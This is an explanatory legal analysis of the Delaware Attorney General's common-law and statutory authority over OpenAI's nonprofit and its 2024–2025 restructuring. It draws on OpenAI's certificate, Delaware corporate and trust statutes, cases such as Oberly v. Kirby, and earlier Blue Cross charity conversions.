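# The Delaware Attorney General's legal authority over OpenAI's nonprofit and charitable assets

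## What makes OpenAI a Delaware charity, and what binds its assets?

Delaware's attorney general is the state's chief law officer and legally represents the people whom Delaware charities exist to serve. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has been headed since 2015 by a Delaware charity, OpenAI, Inc., now called the OpenAI Foundation. Attorney General Kathy Jennings reviewed OpenAI's plans to restructure the business beneath that charity from October 2024 to October 2025, and ultimately declined to object, subject to conditions. Her authority depended on the charity's corporate form and the rules governing its assets.

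### A corporation without owners

An ordinary company has shareholders, who elect the board and can sue it. Delaware also allows nonstock corporations, which section 114 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* defines as corporations without authority to issue capital stock. Under the same section, a nonstock corporation is nonprofit if nobody holds a "membership interest" in it, which normally means a share of its profits and losses or a right to distributions of its assets. If it is also exempt from federal tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, the provision for charities, it is a charitable nonstock corporation. OpenAI, Inc. meets all these conditions. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), the packet the charity filed to register in California, includes a founding certificate that rules out stock and a letter from the Internal Revenue Service confirming the exemption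 from the day of incorporation.

Section 114 applies much of ordinary corporation law to nonstock corporations by replacing "stockholders" with "members" and "board of directors" with "governing body". The Delaware Code requires a nonstock corporation to have members, although it can still act validly without them. If its governing documents do not identify the members, they are those entitled to vote for the governing body.

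OpenAI's founding documents were slightly inconsistent about whether it had members. A one-line article in its 2015 certificate provided that the corporation would have none, but the bylaws of January 2016 made the serving directors the members. The bylaws gave those members the exclusive right to elect and remove directors, along with votes on dissolution, certain mergers, any amendment of the certificate and any sale of substantially all the assets. The inconsistency made little practical difference because, under either document, the directors chose their own successors and nobody outside the board had a vote. The attorney general fills that gap on behalf of the beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies as "all of humanity".

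OpenAI has always worked from California, which requires charities that do business there to register with its attorney general. But a charity's internal affairs follow the law of the state that incorporated it. American courts apply this rule, called the internal affairs doctrine, when more than one state's law might apply. It covers the relationships among a corporation and its directors, officers and members, including who elects the board, what duties directors owe and how the founding document can change. Without the rule, a corporation active in fifty states might have to follow fifty different sets of directors' duties. External dealings, such as employment or fundraising, remain subject to the law of the place where they happen.

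Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about corporations and trusts without a jury, can also take suits to interpret or enforce a certificate of incorporation or bylaws. How far the doctrine displaces California's law on charitable assets is disputed. In the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to step in and contended that the doctrine did not apply. OpenAI chose not to argue the point in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) while it was cooperating with both states.

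### The certificate of incorporation

OpenAI's incorporator, Jonathan Levy, filed its certificate of incorporation with Delaware's Secretary of State on December 8, 2015. The certificate is short, and two of its articles contain most of the terms that make OpenAI a charity and restrict its assets.

Under article three, the corporation exists exclusively for charitable or educational purposes, and its specific purpose is to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The article states that the technology "will benefit the public" and that the corporation will seek to open-source it "when applicable", which gives the board considerable discretion. It also states that the corporation is "not organized for the private gain of any person".

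Article five declares the corporation's property "irrevocably dedicated" to those purposes. No part of its income or assets may ever benefit a director, an officer, a member or any private person. If the corporation dissolves, whatever remains after its debts are paid must go to another tax-exempt charitable, educational or religious organization, or to a government for a public purpose.

The purpose clause has since changed, though the bar on private gain stayed. Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), which legal and AI experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees addressed to Bonta and Jennings, quotes the later wording: "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". (OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) The 2015 clause describes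 an activity, funding and distributing research, which an ordinary grant-making foundation could carry on. A foundation that only made grants would have a harder time showing that it was pursuing the outcome described in the later clause.

People on both sides of the restructuring argued from the newer clause. The letter's signatories stressed that building AGI is not itself the purpose. They cited OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for the view that the mission is for AGI to go well, whoever builds it. They also cited the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles that commits the organization to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. OpenAI relied on a different passage of the Charter, under which it must be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence over how the technology turns out. On that reading, raising very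 large sums of money serves the purpose. The certificate does not rank the two passages, but it does rank private gain below the purpose, which makes it harder to defend any reading that lets investors' demands settle the question.

### The for-profit arm and the value of control

According to Not for Private Gain, OpenAI raised $130.5 million from donors as a nonprofit. That was far too little to pay for the computing power it wanted. GPT-3, its 2020 language model, needed more than 17,000 times as much computation as the first GPT, released in 2018. In 2019 the board therefore created a for-profit partnership, OpenAI, L.P., under the nonprofit's control.

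The charity transferred certain assets to the partnership. In return, according to OpenAI, it received a capped equity stake equal to their fair market value, based on an independent valuation commissioned by the board. It also held the residual stake, which entitled it to everything above the capped returns of investors and employees. Investors received notice that the duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and that the partnership might never make one. Only a minority of the charity's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and those directors could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

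The charity thus owned two things of value, a financial stake in the business and the power to run it. When OpenAI described the charity's assets in 2025, it named "principally, its capped and residual equity stakes" and did not list control. But article five covers "the property of this corporation" without limiting it to securities, and buyers routinely pay extra for the right to choose and dismiss the people who run a company. A charity that gives up that right for nothing is therefore giving away something of value.

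The stronger reason is the nonprofit's purpose. The nonprofit could spend dividends on clinics and scholarships, but it could not use them to hold back the release of a dangerous model. Not for Private Gain argued that no sum of money could advance this purpose as much as control over a leading AI company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had supplied much of the material for that argument in May 2023, when he testified to Congress that the nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit arm, that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was humanity, and that AGI technologies were reserved for the nonprofit to govern.

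Delaware's *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act*, which concerns charities' investments and endowments, sets apart "program-related assets", which a charity holds mainly to accomplish its purpose and not mainly as an investment. Control over OpenAI's for-profit arm fits this definition well, although the definition was not written for such a case.

### What the Delaware Code adds

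The certificate binds only OpenAI, while the statutes in the table apply more broadly, some to corporations and others to trusts. A trust is an arrangement in which a trustee holds property for a purpose set by the donor. Unlike a corporation, it is not a separate legal person.

| Provision | What the charity wants to do | Limit | Binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title 8, §§ 255–256 | Merge into another nonstock corporation | No authority if charitable status would suffer | Corporation |
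| Title 8, §§ 257–258 | Merge into a stock corporation | Same | Corporation |
| Title 8, § 264 | Merge into a limited liability company | Same | Corporation |
| Title 8, § 266 | Convert into an unincorporated business or an out-of-state corporation | Same | Corporation |
| Title 8, § 363 | Merge with a public benefit corporation | Flat bar | Corporation |
| Title 8, §§ 271, 276 | Sell all its assets, or dissolve | Votes of the governing body and any voting members | Corporation |
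| Title 12, § 3541 | Change a charitable purpose | Narrow grounds, normally in court | Trust |

The merger and conversion sections of the Delaware Code both provide that nothing in them "shall be deemed to authorize" a transaction that would cause a charitable nonstock corporation's charitable status to be "lost or impaired". The sections withhold permission for such a transaction rather than making it an offense, but the effect is much the same, because a corporation can merge or convert only by a procedure that the law supplies. A stock corporation may, however, merge into a charity, so long as the charity survives.

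A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' returns. A Delaware charity has no direct way to become one under sections 266 and 363 of the state's corporation law. Section 266 does not include Delaware stock corporations among the forms a corporation may convert into. Section 363, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, forbids any merger between a nonprofit nonstock corporation and a PBC, regardless of what would happen to the nonprofit's charitable status.

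Under the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* provisions, a nonstock corporation may sell all its assets if its governing body thinks the terms are expedient and in the corporation's best interests, and a majority of its voting members agree. Under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, the same people made up both groups. Neither the section on sales nor the one on dissolving a nonstock corporation requires the attorney general's approval. By contrast, a neighboring section on breaking up joint ventures with two equal owners requires the petitioner, if the venture is a charity, to send the attorney general a copy of the petition within a week. Article five of OpenAI's certificate would still keep the proceeds of a sale charitable, but it would not guarantee a good price or settle whether money is an acceptable substitute for control. Those questions depend on the directors' duties.

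The last row of the table concerns cy pres ("as near as possible"), the doctrine under which a court redirects property to a similar purpose when its charitable purpose fails, rather than returning it to the donor's heirs. Delaware has become stricter about when a court may do this. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 35, Part IV, Title 12*, which introduced section 3541, let the Court of Chancery act once a purpose had become "indefinite or impossible or impractical of fulfillment". Under the current Delaware Code, the purpose must have become unconstitutional, or the trust must otherwise no longer serve any charitable purpose (or any of the noncharitable purposes that Delaware permits). The court then applies the property consistently with the donor's purposes, unless the trust document directs otherwise. Section 3342 provides the only other way to alter the purpose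 of a charitable trust.

Section 3541 applies to trusts, and OpenAI, Inc. is a corporation. But a corporation can be a trustee of particular funds, so the section may still apply to some of OpenAI's assets. Allen (1994), in *In re Estate of du Pont*, considered such a case. The Medical Center of Delaware held money under a will and asked the court to approve a use that the will did not contemplate, and the attorney general opposed the request. OpenAI's bylaws also allowed for this possibility, letting the board redirect grant money within the certificate's purposes "subject to any charitable trust imposed on such funds". Bonta's petitioners contended that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, and OpenAI replied that the claim had no basis in fact or law.

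The disagreement matters because a gift held in trust has a fixed purpose unless the narrow statutory grounds apply, while the use of a gift the corporation owns outright follows the certificate, which the directors can vote to amend subject to their duties. Money that a donor gave with written restrictions falls between the two. A Delaware statute lets a court modify a restriction on a charity's fund when it has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful, after the attorney general has had a chance to be heard. The statute defines "institution" broadly enough to include corporations, but its closing section limits the statute to "trusts and estates" within its definitions, so its reach over a corporation like OpenAI is uncertain. Even if it does reach OpenAI, it excludes program-related assets and would probably not apply to control of the business.

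### The plans of 2024 and 2025

Accounts differ on whether the 2024 plan was to convert the nonprofit itself into a PBC. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, in response to news that OpenAI intended to do so. The distinction matters legally because section 266 of the statute does not provide for such a conversion, and section 363 blocks a merger that would achieve the same result.

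Under the plan OpenAI announced that December, the for-profit arm would instead become a PBC and "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would remain a charity, holding shares in the PBC and hiring staff for work in health care, education and science. The merger and conversion limits did not apply, because the entity changing form was a limited liability company, not a charitable nonstock corporation. The Delaware Code lets such a company become a Delaware corporation. At most, if the charity gave up control, that might have counted as a sale of substantially all its assets, which the directors could have approved in their other role as members.

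The certificate was an obstacle to the December plan. Not for Private Gain argued that surrendering control would be *ultra vires*, beyond the corporation's powers, because it threatened the charitable purpose. PBC law supports that concern. Under the Delaware Code, a PBC's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. They owe the public no duty on account of that benefit. Only shareholders who own at least 2 percent of the stock, or in a listed company $2 million worth if that is less, can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. The mission that had bound the charity's directors would have become one of several interests for the PBC's directors to balance, and enforcement would have been left to shareholders.

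On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The for-profit arm would still become a PBC, with the same mission as the charity. The charity would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, could remove them at any time, and would have to consent to a change of mission or a sale. OpenAI also said the charity would be a large shareholder. This met most of the objection under the purpose clause, but the objection about property remained. The charity would still be exchanging its old economic rights, including everything above the investors' caps, for an ordinary shareholding whose size had not been announced. If the shares were worth less than the rights, the difference would go to private investors, which article five forbids.

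The charity's control of the board did not settle what the board would have to do. Not for Private Gain's *Update* (2025) said the new plan might be "a step in the right direction" and, because the plan lacked detail, assessed it under Delaware's default rules. Under those rules, directors appointed by the charity would still have to weigh its mission against shareholders' returns, even in decisions about safety. The conditions of October 2025 changed that requirement.

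## What can the attorney general do, and what must she prove?

Most of the Delaware attorney general's authority over charities comes from common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, and no single statute lists what she may do. The Delaware Code's *State Department of Justice* chapter preserves that authority by continuing whatever powers the office held under the constitution, statutes and common law before 1969. Court decisions therefore set the limits of her authority, and none of them concerned a business like OpenAI's.

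### Who can sue for the beneficiaries

In *Trustees of New Castle Common v. Gordy* (1952), the Delaware Supreme Court said the attorney general is "usually a necessary party" to a suit over a charitable trust, because the state acts as guardian of the public's interest in charities. A corporation that held common land in New Castle for charity had agreed to sell some of it, and the only parties to the suit to enforce the contract were the seller and the buyers. The court raised the attorney general's absence on its own and halted the case until the attorney general had joined it and had a chance to be heard. Both sides probably wanted the court to uphold the sale, so neither had a reason to argue against it. The same problem arises when a charity's board and its investors agree on a restructuring.

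The next question was whether anyone besides the attorney general could sue. Howard Hughes, the industrialist, founded a medical research institute in Delaware in 1953, made himself its sole trustee, and died in 1976 without naming a successor. In 1978 the institute's executive committee rewrote the certificate of incorporation to abolish the office of trustee and take over its powers. Attorney General Richard Wier and William Lummis, who administered Hughes's estate in Delaware, sued over who should control the institute. The institute accepted Wier's right to sue but not Lummis's.

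In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed Lummis from the case. The court held that a donor who has given money away completely keeps no right to supervise its use, and that the donor's heirs have no such right either. Heirs might be indifferent or even hostile to the institution that received money they might have inherited. The attorney general has "the exclusive power to bring actions to enforce charitable trusts". The court reasoned that a charity's beneficiaries are a large and changing group, hardly any of whom can show that they will certainly receive something, and that charities would face endless litigation if each could sue.

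Delaware courts have also heard suits from a charity's own members and from directors removed by a rival, so calling the attorney general's power to sue "exclusive" slightly overstates it. These exceptions give the public little help in OpenAI's case, because its 2016 bylaws made the directors the only members.

The attorney general has the same role in cases involving very small charities. The Stephen A. Marks Foundation lost its only director when its founder died in 2022. His widow, Mary Marks, gave away about $80,000 of its money in August 2023, held a meeting the next March that purported to elect her as director, and later asked the court to backdate her election to the time of the gifts. The attorney general entered the case, accepted Marks as director, and objected to any starting date before Marks had filed her petition. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In the Matter of The Stephen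 A. Marks Foundation, Inc.* (2026), a magistrate recommended denying the request. He relied on the statute for repairing defective corporate acts, which does not allow an election to be moved to a day when none took place, rather than on the attorney general's objection. The report is weak precedent because it came from a magistrate and was still open to challenge when he issued it, but it shows that the attorney general normally appears in court as a party whose arguments the judge may accept or reject.

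### Corporate law and the Kirby share swap

What the attorney general must prove depends on whether a court treats the charity as a trust or as a corporation. *Denckla v. Independence Foundation*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1963, arose from a family quarrel over a foundation William H. Donner had endowed. To separate the two factions, the foundation's directors gave about 55 percent of its assets, roughly $25 million, to a new foundation with the same purposes. Two of Donner's daughters, who were members, sued, arguing that the directors were trustees and that trustees may not give someone else control of their trust.

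The court assumed that this was correct for trusts but held that it did not matter, because someone who gives property outright to a charitable corporation creates no trust in the technical sense. The assets are trust funds only "in a loose sense", and the certificate and bylaws determine how the corporation may use them. The corporation must spend them on its charitable purposes and stay within its powers. The court made an exception for gifts that come with express limits or conditions. The size of the grant was for the directors to judge.

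The Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) extended this reasoning to a deal in which a charity's directors had a financial interest. The F.M. Kirby Foundation owned 15 percent of Alleghany Corporation, a holding company, and that stake made up 80 percent of the foundation's assets. Federal tax law gave the foundation until 1986 to reduce the stake to 2 percent or pay a special tax. Alleghany proposed to take back the shares in exchange for American Express stock, which would also spare Alleghany the tax on its own gains. The foundation's four directors, Fred Kirby and his three siblings, all held large blocks of Alleghany stock, and Fred ran both organizations.

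He considered hiring an investment banker for the foundation but left the negotiations to its longtime lawyer, Harry Weyher, who had no authority to look for other buyers. Alleghany hired Merrill Lynch, which wanted a discount because the foundation had to sell. Weyher wanted a premium because Alleghany would save so much tax. After several weeks they settled on market prices, though no banker ever advised the foundation that the price was fair. The foundation exchanged 1,118,826 Alleghany shares for 2,062,940 American Express shares, or about 1.84 for each one. At Alleghany's price of about $77, the shares it gave up were worth roughly $86 million.

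Attorney General Charles Oberly challenged the swap after joining a suit among the Kirbys over control of the foundation. He asked the court to apply trust law, which almost forbids self-dealing by trustees. The court refused, reasoning that a founder who chooses a corporation also chooses its more flexible rules. A conflicted deal can stand if independent directors or a court approve it. A charity's beneficiaries, unlike shareholders, cannot protect themselves against such a deal, so the attorney general "holds the power and bears the duty" of challenging it in court if no independent committee approved it and he considers it harmful. If he does not challenge the deal, he effectively ratifies it for the beneficiaries. The court set no deadline for a challenge.

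All four directors had a conflict of interest, so they could not form an independent committee and had to prove entire fairness, meaning that both the bargaining and the price were fair. The trial judge dismissed the case after hearing Oberly's evidence, before the directors had called any witnesses. The Supreme Court held that Oberly's evidence had itself proved the deal fair.

The court judged the price by comparing the swap with what the foundation could have obtained elsewhere. A public sale would have required costly registration and pushed down the share price, and a private buyer would have demanded a discount because it could not resell for two years. The market price was better than either. Oberly argued that the foundation deserved part of Alleghany's tax saving of about $26 million, but the court valued the shares by their worth to the foundation, not to Alleghany. It also excused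 the lack of a banker's opinion, which would have been expensive and probably would not have changed the decision.

Oberly asked the court to appoint additional, independent directors who could approve or reject the deal, not to undo the swap or remove the existing directors. This also puzzled the judges, who thought it inconsistent with his claim that the existing directors had been disloyal. In a footnote, the court confirmed that Delaware judges can remove a "faithless fiduciary" from a charity's board. They can also cancel an unfair deal or, where that is impractical, award damages.

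### What a court would ask about OpenAI

A court would probably have applied the tests from *Oberly* to OpenAI's restructuring. One test applies whether or not the directors have a conflict of interest. Under that test, an action is beyond the corporation's powers if it poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's goals or jeopardizes its assets, even if independent directors approve it.

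This is hard to prove. The Kirby Foundation's certificate required at least three members, but Fred was the only one for eleven years, secretly appointed his wife and children, and then used their votes to remove his siblings from the board. The court agreed that he had violated the certificate but found no threat to the charity. In his 23 years of management, its assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million and its annual grants from $200,000 to $8 million. The judges also declined to second-guess the wisdom of decisions that were valid on their face.

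An attorney general therefore needs more than evidence of bad governance. Against OpenAI's December 2024 plan, Jennings could have pointed to the charity's concrete loss of control over the technology its purpose concerns. The May 2025 plan kept that control. To challenge it on the same ground, she would have had to show that the new company's duty to balance its mission against shareholders' interests would distort its decisions about safety. That is a prediction, which is hard to describe as "palpable and identifiable."

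If the charity's purpose is not under clear threat, the next issue is who approved the deal. OpenAI told California in May 2025 that most of the nonprofit's directors were independent, and named eight. Approval by directors who really are independent would move the burden of proof from the board to the attorney general. The Supreme Court said judges should examine such an approval more closely at a charity than at an ordinary company, but did not say how much more closely.

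Whether a director is independent also depends on the facts, whatever the board says. The court counted two of the Kirby siblings as conflicted even though they had no role at Alleghany and only owned its stock. Fred and his brother had stayed out of Alleghany's vote, but that didn't help because they had voted on the charity's side. Jennings would have needed to know what each OpenAI director owned in the for-profit arm, and perhaps in its investors and suppliers.

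The statute behind this part of the test has changed since 1991. Section 144 of the corporation law, which covers deals in which directors have an interest, then referred only to shareholders, so the court applied it to the Kirbys by analogy. *New Day for Nonstock Corporations* (Zeberkiewicz and Rohrbacher, 2011) explains that amendments in 2010 clarified which parts of corporation law cover corporations without stock. Under the Delaware Code, all but one paragraph of section 144 now applies to nonprofits. This probably doesn't change the closer scrutiny of charities, because the court based that scrutiny on their directors' special duty to the charitable purpose, not on section 144.

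If too few directors were independent, the board would have to prove entire fairness, and two of the facts that helped the Kirbys would be missing. The first is that the Kirby Foundation faced a deadline to sell, so the court compared the swap only with other sales. No law forced OpenAI's nonprofit to give up its economic rights, so a court could compare the new shares with keeping those rights. But OpenAI wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its existing structure, and that those who did invest had made their money conditional on changing it. If so, the old rights might have lost value as competitors outspent the company.

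The Kirby block also did not give its holder control of Alleghany. The court noted that buyers pay a "control premium" for a block that does. If OpenAI's nonprofit had given up control, as the December plan proposed, a fair price would have had to include that premium.

The standard for fair bargaining looks undemanding, since one lawyer with no authority to seek other buyers satisfied it. But the Kirbys were excused for not getting a banker's opinion partly because of the expense, and that excuse would not work for an organization of OpenAI's size. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit in February 2025. OpenAI dismissed the bid as a sham, but even a small error in valuing assets on that scale could cost the charity billions.

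### Are the assets held in trust?

The *Petition for Attorney General Action*, which a coalition sent to California in April 2025, relied on trust law. It argued that a charity organized and operating in California holds all its assets in a charitable trust. OpenAI had dropped the commitment to open-sourcing in its original purpose clause, and the coalition argued that money donated before the change, and the products built with it, could not lawfully serve the new purpose.

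OpenAI replied that the claim failed even if such a trust existed, because nobody alleged that the charity had diverted its equity in the for-profit arm. OpenAI wrote that in the California cases the petition cited, fundraisers had deceived donors or charities had given assets to their own members. OpenAI took no position on whether Musk's early donations had created an enforceable trust, since that question was already before a court.

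The coalition's general premise would fail in Delaware. Under *Denckla*, an unconditional gift to a charitable corporation creates no technical trust, although a particular donor could still prove that a gift came with express conditions. The distinction between a trust and a charitable corporation might not matter much for a conflicted deal. The court wrote in *Oberly* that even if the Kirby Foundation had been a trust, the attorney general could not have canceled the swap on his own authority. The trustees would have had to prove that the swap served the beneficiaries' best interests, a burden the court thought close to entire fairness.

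The complaint about the changed purpose is stronger. Both Donner foundations had the same purposes, so *Denckla* did not settle whether a charity can spend old gifts on a new purpose after amending its certificate. An attorney general could also argue, without relying on trust law, that the irrevocable dedication in article five of OpenAI's certificate binds whatever the charity acquired while the original purpose clause was in force. OpenAI could reply that the certificate always allowed for amendment, and neither Delaware decision resolves the point.

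### A power to sue, without a power to license

Statutes add to the attorney general's common-law power. The Delaware Code lets her investigate "matters involving the public peace, safety and justice" and subpoena witnesses and evidence. A separate section lets her or any assistant compel people to appear and produce evidence. Neither provision is limited to criminal cases, but neither mentions charities, so a board could dispute a particular demand. She can also act against misleading fundraising under the Delaware Code's *Charitable/Fraternal Solicitation* provisions, which would cover false promises to donors but not a restructuring.

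Her most drastic option is section 284 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets her ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its powers. The court can appoint trustees or receivers to wind up the corporation's affairs. Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024) describes revocation as rare and reserved for severe and continual crimes. Its Delaware example is Backpage, a website that repeatedly advertised prostitution and child exploitation and lost its legal existence in 2018 under a parallel law for limited liability companies. Revocation would be a poor remedy for a dispute over OpenAI's share price or control, because it would destroy the charity whose control she was trying to protect.

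Delaware appears to have no general rule requiring a charity to notify the attorney general before it sells its assets. The Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in Delaware*, an undated survey, found no defined requirement to notify her of a sale or of an amendment to the certificate. The Delaware Code's sections on asset sales and dissolution don't mention such a notice either. Near its entry on sales, the survey quotes a statute on shareholders' right to have a court value their shares in a merger, but section 114 of the corporation law excludes nonprofits from that statute. Nonprofit health care is an exception. The Code has a separate subchapter on its conversion, which suggests that legislators wrote special rules for a type of charity when they wanted them.

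The attorney general can therefore sue over a charity's deal but generally cannot require the charity to get her approval first. A board confident of its case can sign without asking her, but she may later persuade a court to cancel the deal. That risk gives the board and its investors a strong reason to consult her first. Her agreement not to object is also valuable because a decision not to sue can count as ratification.

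### Dependence on one official

The arrangement leaves the public dependent on a single officeholder. Open Casebook's *Non-Profit Corporations, Charities, and Foundations* notes that attorneys general are often the only authority over charities, in a country with 1.8 million nonprofits. In the Kirby case, Oberly himself argued that it was unfair to make beneficiaries rely on "the inclination and budget of a public official", and that the court should therefore forbid conflicted deals altogether.

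The Delaware Supreme Court answered that Delaware law clearly makes the attorney general responsible for protecting beneficiaries. If a board ignored a ban, the attorney general would still have to go to court to enforce it.

This argument is right about the attorney general's inclination but less convincing about her budget. Under a ban, she would only have to prove that the directors had a conflict. Under the fairness test, she also has to contest the bargaining, the price and the alternatives, against directors who know the business far better. The Kirby suit began in 1986, went to trial in 1989 and ended in 1991, over a deal worth less than a thousandth of Musk's bid for OpenAI's nonprofit. Placing the burden of proof on conflicted directors offsets some of that disadvantage, but only once she has sued. The rule in *Gordy* does not solve this problem, because it brings her into cases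 that someone else has already started, and a board and its investors can complete a restructuring by contract without going before a judge.

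## What had earlier conversions of charities established?

Most American precedents for turning nonprofits into companies come from health insurance. The Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans, regional insurers that began as nonprofits, started converting in the 1990s, and state officials had to decide how much of their value belonged to the public. In the OpenAI dispute, a coalition's *Petition for Attorney General Action* urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to follow those cases. It is unclear whether Jennings's office in Delaware relied on any of them, but her common-law power to review OpenAI did not depend on them.

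### Delaware's law on health conversions

Blue Cross Blue Shield of Delaware spent about fifteen years looking for a larger partner. Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004), a state-by-state survey, describes the insurer's 1996 proposal to merge with its New Jersey counterpart. The New Jersey plan would have paid $5 million for the for-profit subsidiary that held all of the Delaware insurer's business operations. The Delaware nonprofit would have kept $103 million and published comparisons of health services and plans. The state's Department of Insurance halted the deal a month before closing because it worried about the low price and what the money would fund. The two plans abandoned the merger in April 1997. Like OpenAI's larger plan of December 2024, the proposal would have had a charity hand over its operating business and take up other charitable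 work.

CareFirst, the holding company for the Maryland and District of Columbia plans, took in the Delaware insurer in 2000. In November 2001 it announced that it would become for-profit and sell itself to WellPoint, a California insurer. Delaware's attorney general and governor each proposed a conversion law in 2002, but neither passed. *An Act to Amend Title 29 of the Delaware Code*, which introduced the Not-for-profit Healthcare Conversion Act, became law on June 30, 2004, after Maryland had blocked the CareFirst sale that prompted it.

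The Act gives the attorney general a stronger role than she has over other charities. A nonprofit health organization must notify her 180 days before it closes a conversion. She then makes the first determination of the "public benefit asset", which is the part of the organization's fair market value that it holds in trust for the public. The Court of Chancery must approve her figure, and the money goes to a new foundation serving Delaware's unmet health needs.

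The rules for the foundation's board are designed to keep the old management out. Nine organizations, including the state chamber of commerce, the AFL-CIO and the nurses' association, each choose one member of a community committee. The committee nominates at least 30 Delaware residents, and the governor appoints 9 to 15 directors from that list with the Senate's consent. Nobody who was a director, officer or manager of the converting nonprofit may serve. The foundation must also bar grants that would benefit the new for-profit company.

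Attorney General Beau Biden tried to use the Act in 2011, but the legislature overruled him. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Delaware had agreed to affiliate with Highmark, a much larger nonprofit insurer in Pittsburgh. Biden ruled on June 1 that the deal was a conversion even though both parties were nonprofits. The ruling meant that a foundation had to receive part of the insurer's reserves, which the Associated Press' *Blue Cross says Delaware law threatens deal* (2011) put at $175 million.

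Blue Cross replied that the reserves would stay in Delaware, and that Highmark had kept the right to withdraw if the deal counted as a conversion. Blue Cross's lobbyist argued that legislators had meant to stop out-of-state companies from taking over nonprofits for profit. Biden asked why the insurer needed the law changed if the reserves were staying. After the hearing, the insurer's general counsel partly answered him by saying he assumed Highmark was counting on the reserves to pay claims if necessary.

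Within six weeks of the ruling, Delaware exempted affiliations between nonprofits from the Act. The Senate voted 21–0 and the House 34–5, and the governor signed the bill on July 12. That left the decision to the insurance commissioner, Karen Weldin Stewart, who approved the affiliation that December with 49 conditions. According to *Insurance Commissioner Karen Weldin Stewart Announces BCBSD and Highmark Affiliation Decision* (Delaware News, 2011), these set aside some board seats for independent Delaware residents and limited the use of the reserves to the Delaware insurer and its subscribers. Biden called the affiliation "a bad deal for Delawareans". He had wanted an independent foundation to receive $45 million, the part of the reserves he attributed to 75 years of tax breaks, according to *Biden not happy with health care merger* (Cohen, 2012).

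The Act does not apply to OpenAI because it covers only nonprofit hospitals, nursing homes, health insurers and other health care providers, along with their nonprofit affiliates. One clause of the original 2004 definition of a conversion was broader. It included a disposition of the "reserves or control" of "a charitable entity", and it did not mention health care or require the recipient to be a for-profit company. LegiScan's *DE SB146* (2011), a summary of the amending bill, describes the clause as covering any charity "on its face", and the legislature rewrote it.

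Even the old clause would have given Jennings a weak case against OpenAI. The duties to notify the attorney general and to fund a foundation applied only to health care entities, and a foundation for Delaware's health needs would have had little to do with AI. But the Act expressly preserves the attorney general's common-law authority over charitable assets, so OpenAI could not have argued that Delaware had given up oversight of other conversions by legislating only for health care.

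### Blue Cross of California

The California precedent involved far more money. In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its assets into a for-profit subsidiary, and state regulators approved the transfer without requiring any payment to charity. The Department of Corporations later decided that the deal had failed to protect the nonprofit's charitable assets and reopened the case. Blue Cross offered to give a foundation $100 million. The commissioner refused and hired independent consultants to value the company and advise on setting up the foundations. Blue Cross finally agreed to distribute all its assets, worth more than $3.2 billion, in cash and shares in the new company.

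The final sum was 32 times the first offer. Much of the difference arose because Blue Cross had first offered a contribution of a size it chose, while the final settlement kept the nonprofit's whole value charitable. The main task was then to measure that value. The irrevocable dedication in OpenAI's certificate likewise means starting from the nonprofit's whole value.

The money created two foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. The Endowment's chief executive, Brenda Solorzano, signed the 2025 petition. Her organization exists because of the kind of intervention the coalition wanted, so she knew the model firsthand and was perhaps sympathetic to it.

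The coalition mentioned the 1990s conversions only briefly and named none of them. It asked Bonta to transfer OpenAI's charitable assets to independent nonprofits, and it credited "the Attorney General" with the earlier results. In the Blue Cross case, however, Community Catalyst attributes the result to the Department of Corporations, which had to approve the deal. Jennings had no such power over OpenAI, so the case is better evidence of what a fair settlement might contain than of her ability to obtain one.

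A Connecticut case is a closer parallel to her position. The state's insurance department approved the merger of its Blue Cross plan with Anthem, an Indiana-based insurer, in July 1997. The attorney general had stepped aside because the plan had helped his office in its tobacco litigation, so a law firm acted as special attorney general. The firm sued that December to stop Anthem from taking charitable assets out of the state. The state comptroller and a coalition of advocacy and labor groups also sued. Anthem settled in June 1999, eighteen months after the firm sued, by agreeing to pay about $41 million to a foundation. The case shows that a state's lawyers can recover money for charity by suing even after another regulator has approved a deal.

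### What counts as the full price?

The coalition also wanted Elon Musk's bid for the nonprofit's assets to set the minimum valuation. A dispute in Colorado suggests that a bid does not automatically set a minimum. Anthem had offered $160 million for the state's Blue Cross plan if the plan stopped considering other buyers. The plan refused the condition and accepted $155 million. Consumer groups argued that Anthem's higher offer showed what the plan was worth, but the Colorado Court of Appeals ruled against them, and the state's Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2001. Delaware courts need not follow Colorado's, but under *Oberly* a serious rival bid would at least be evidence of what the charity could have obtained elsewhere.

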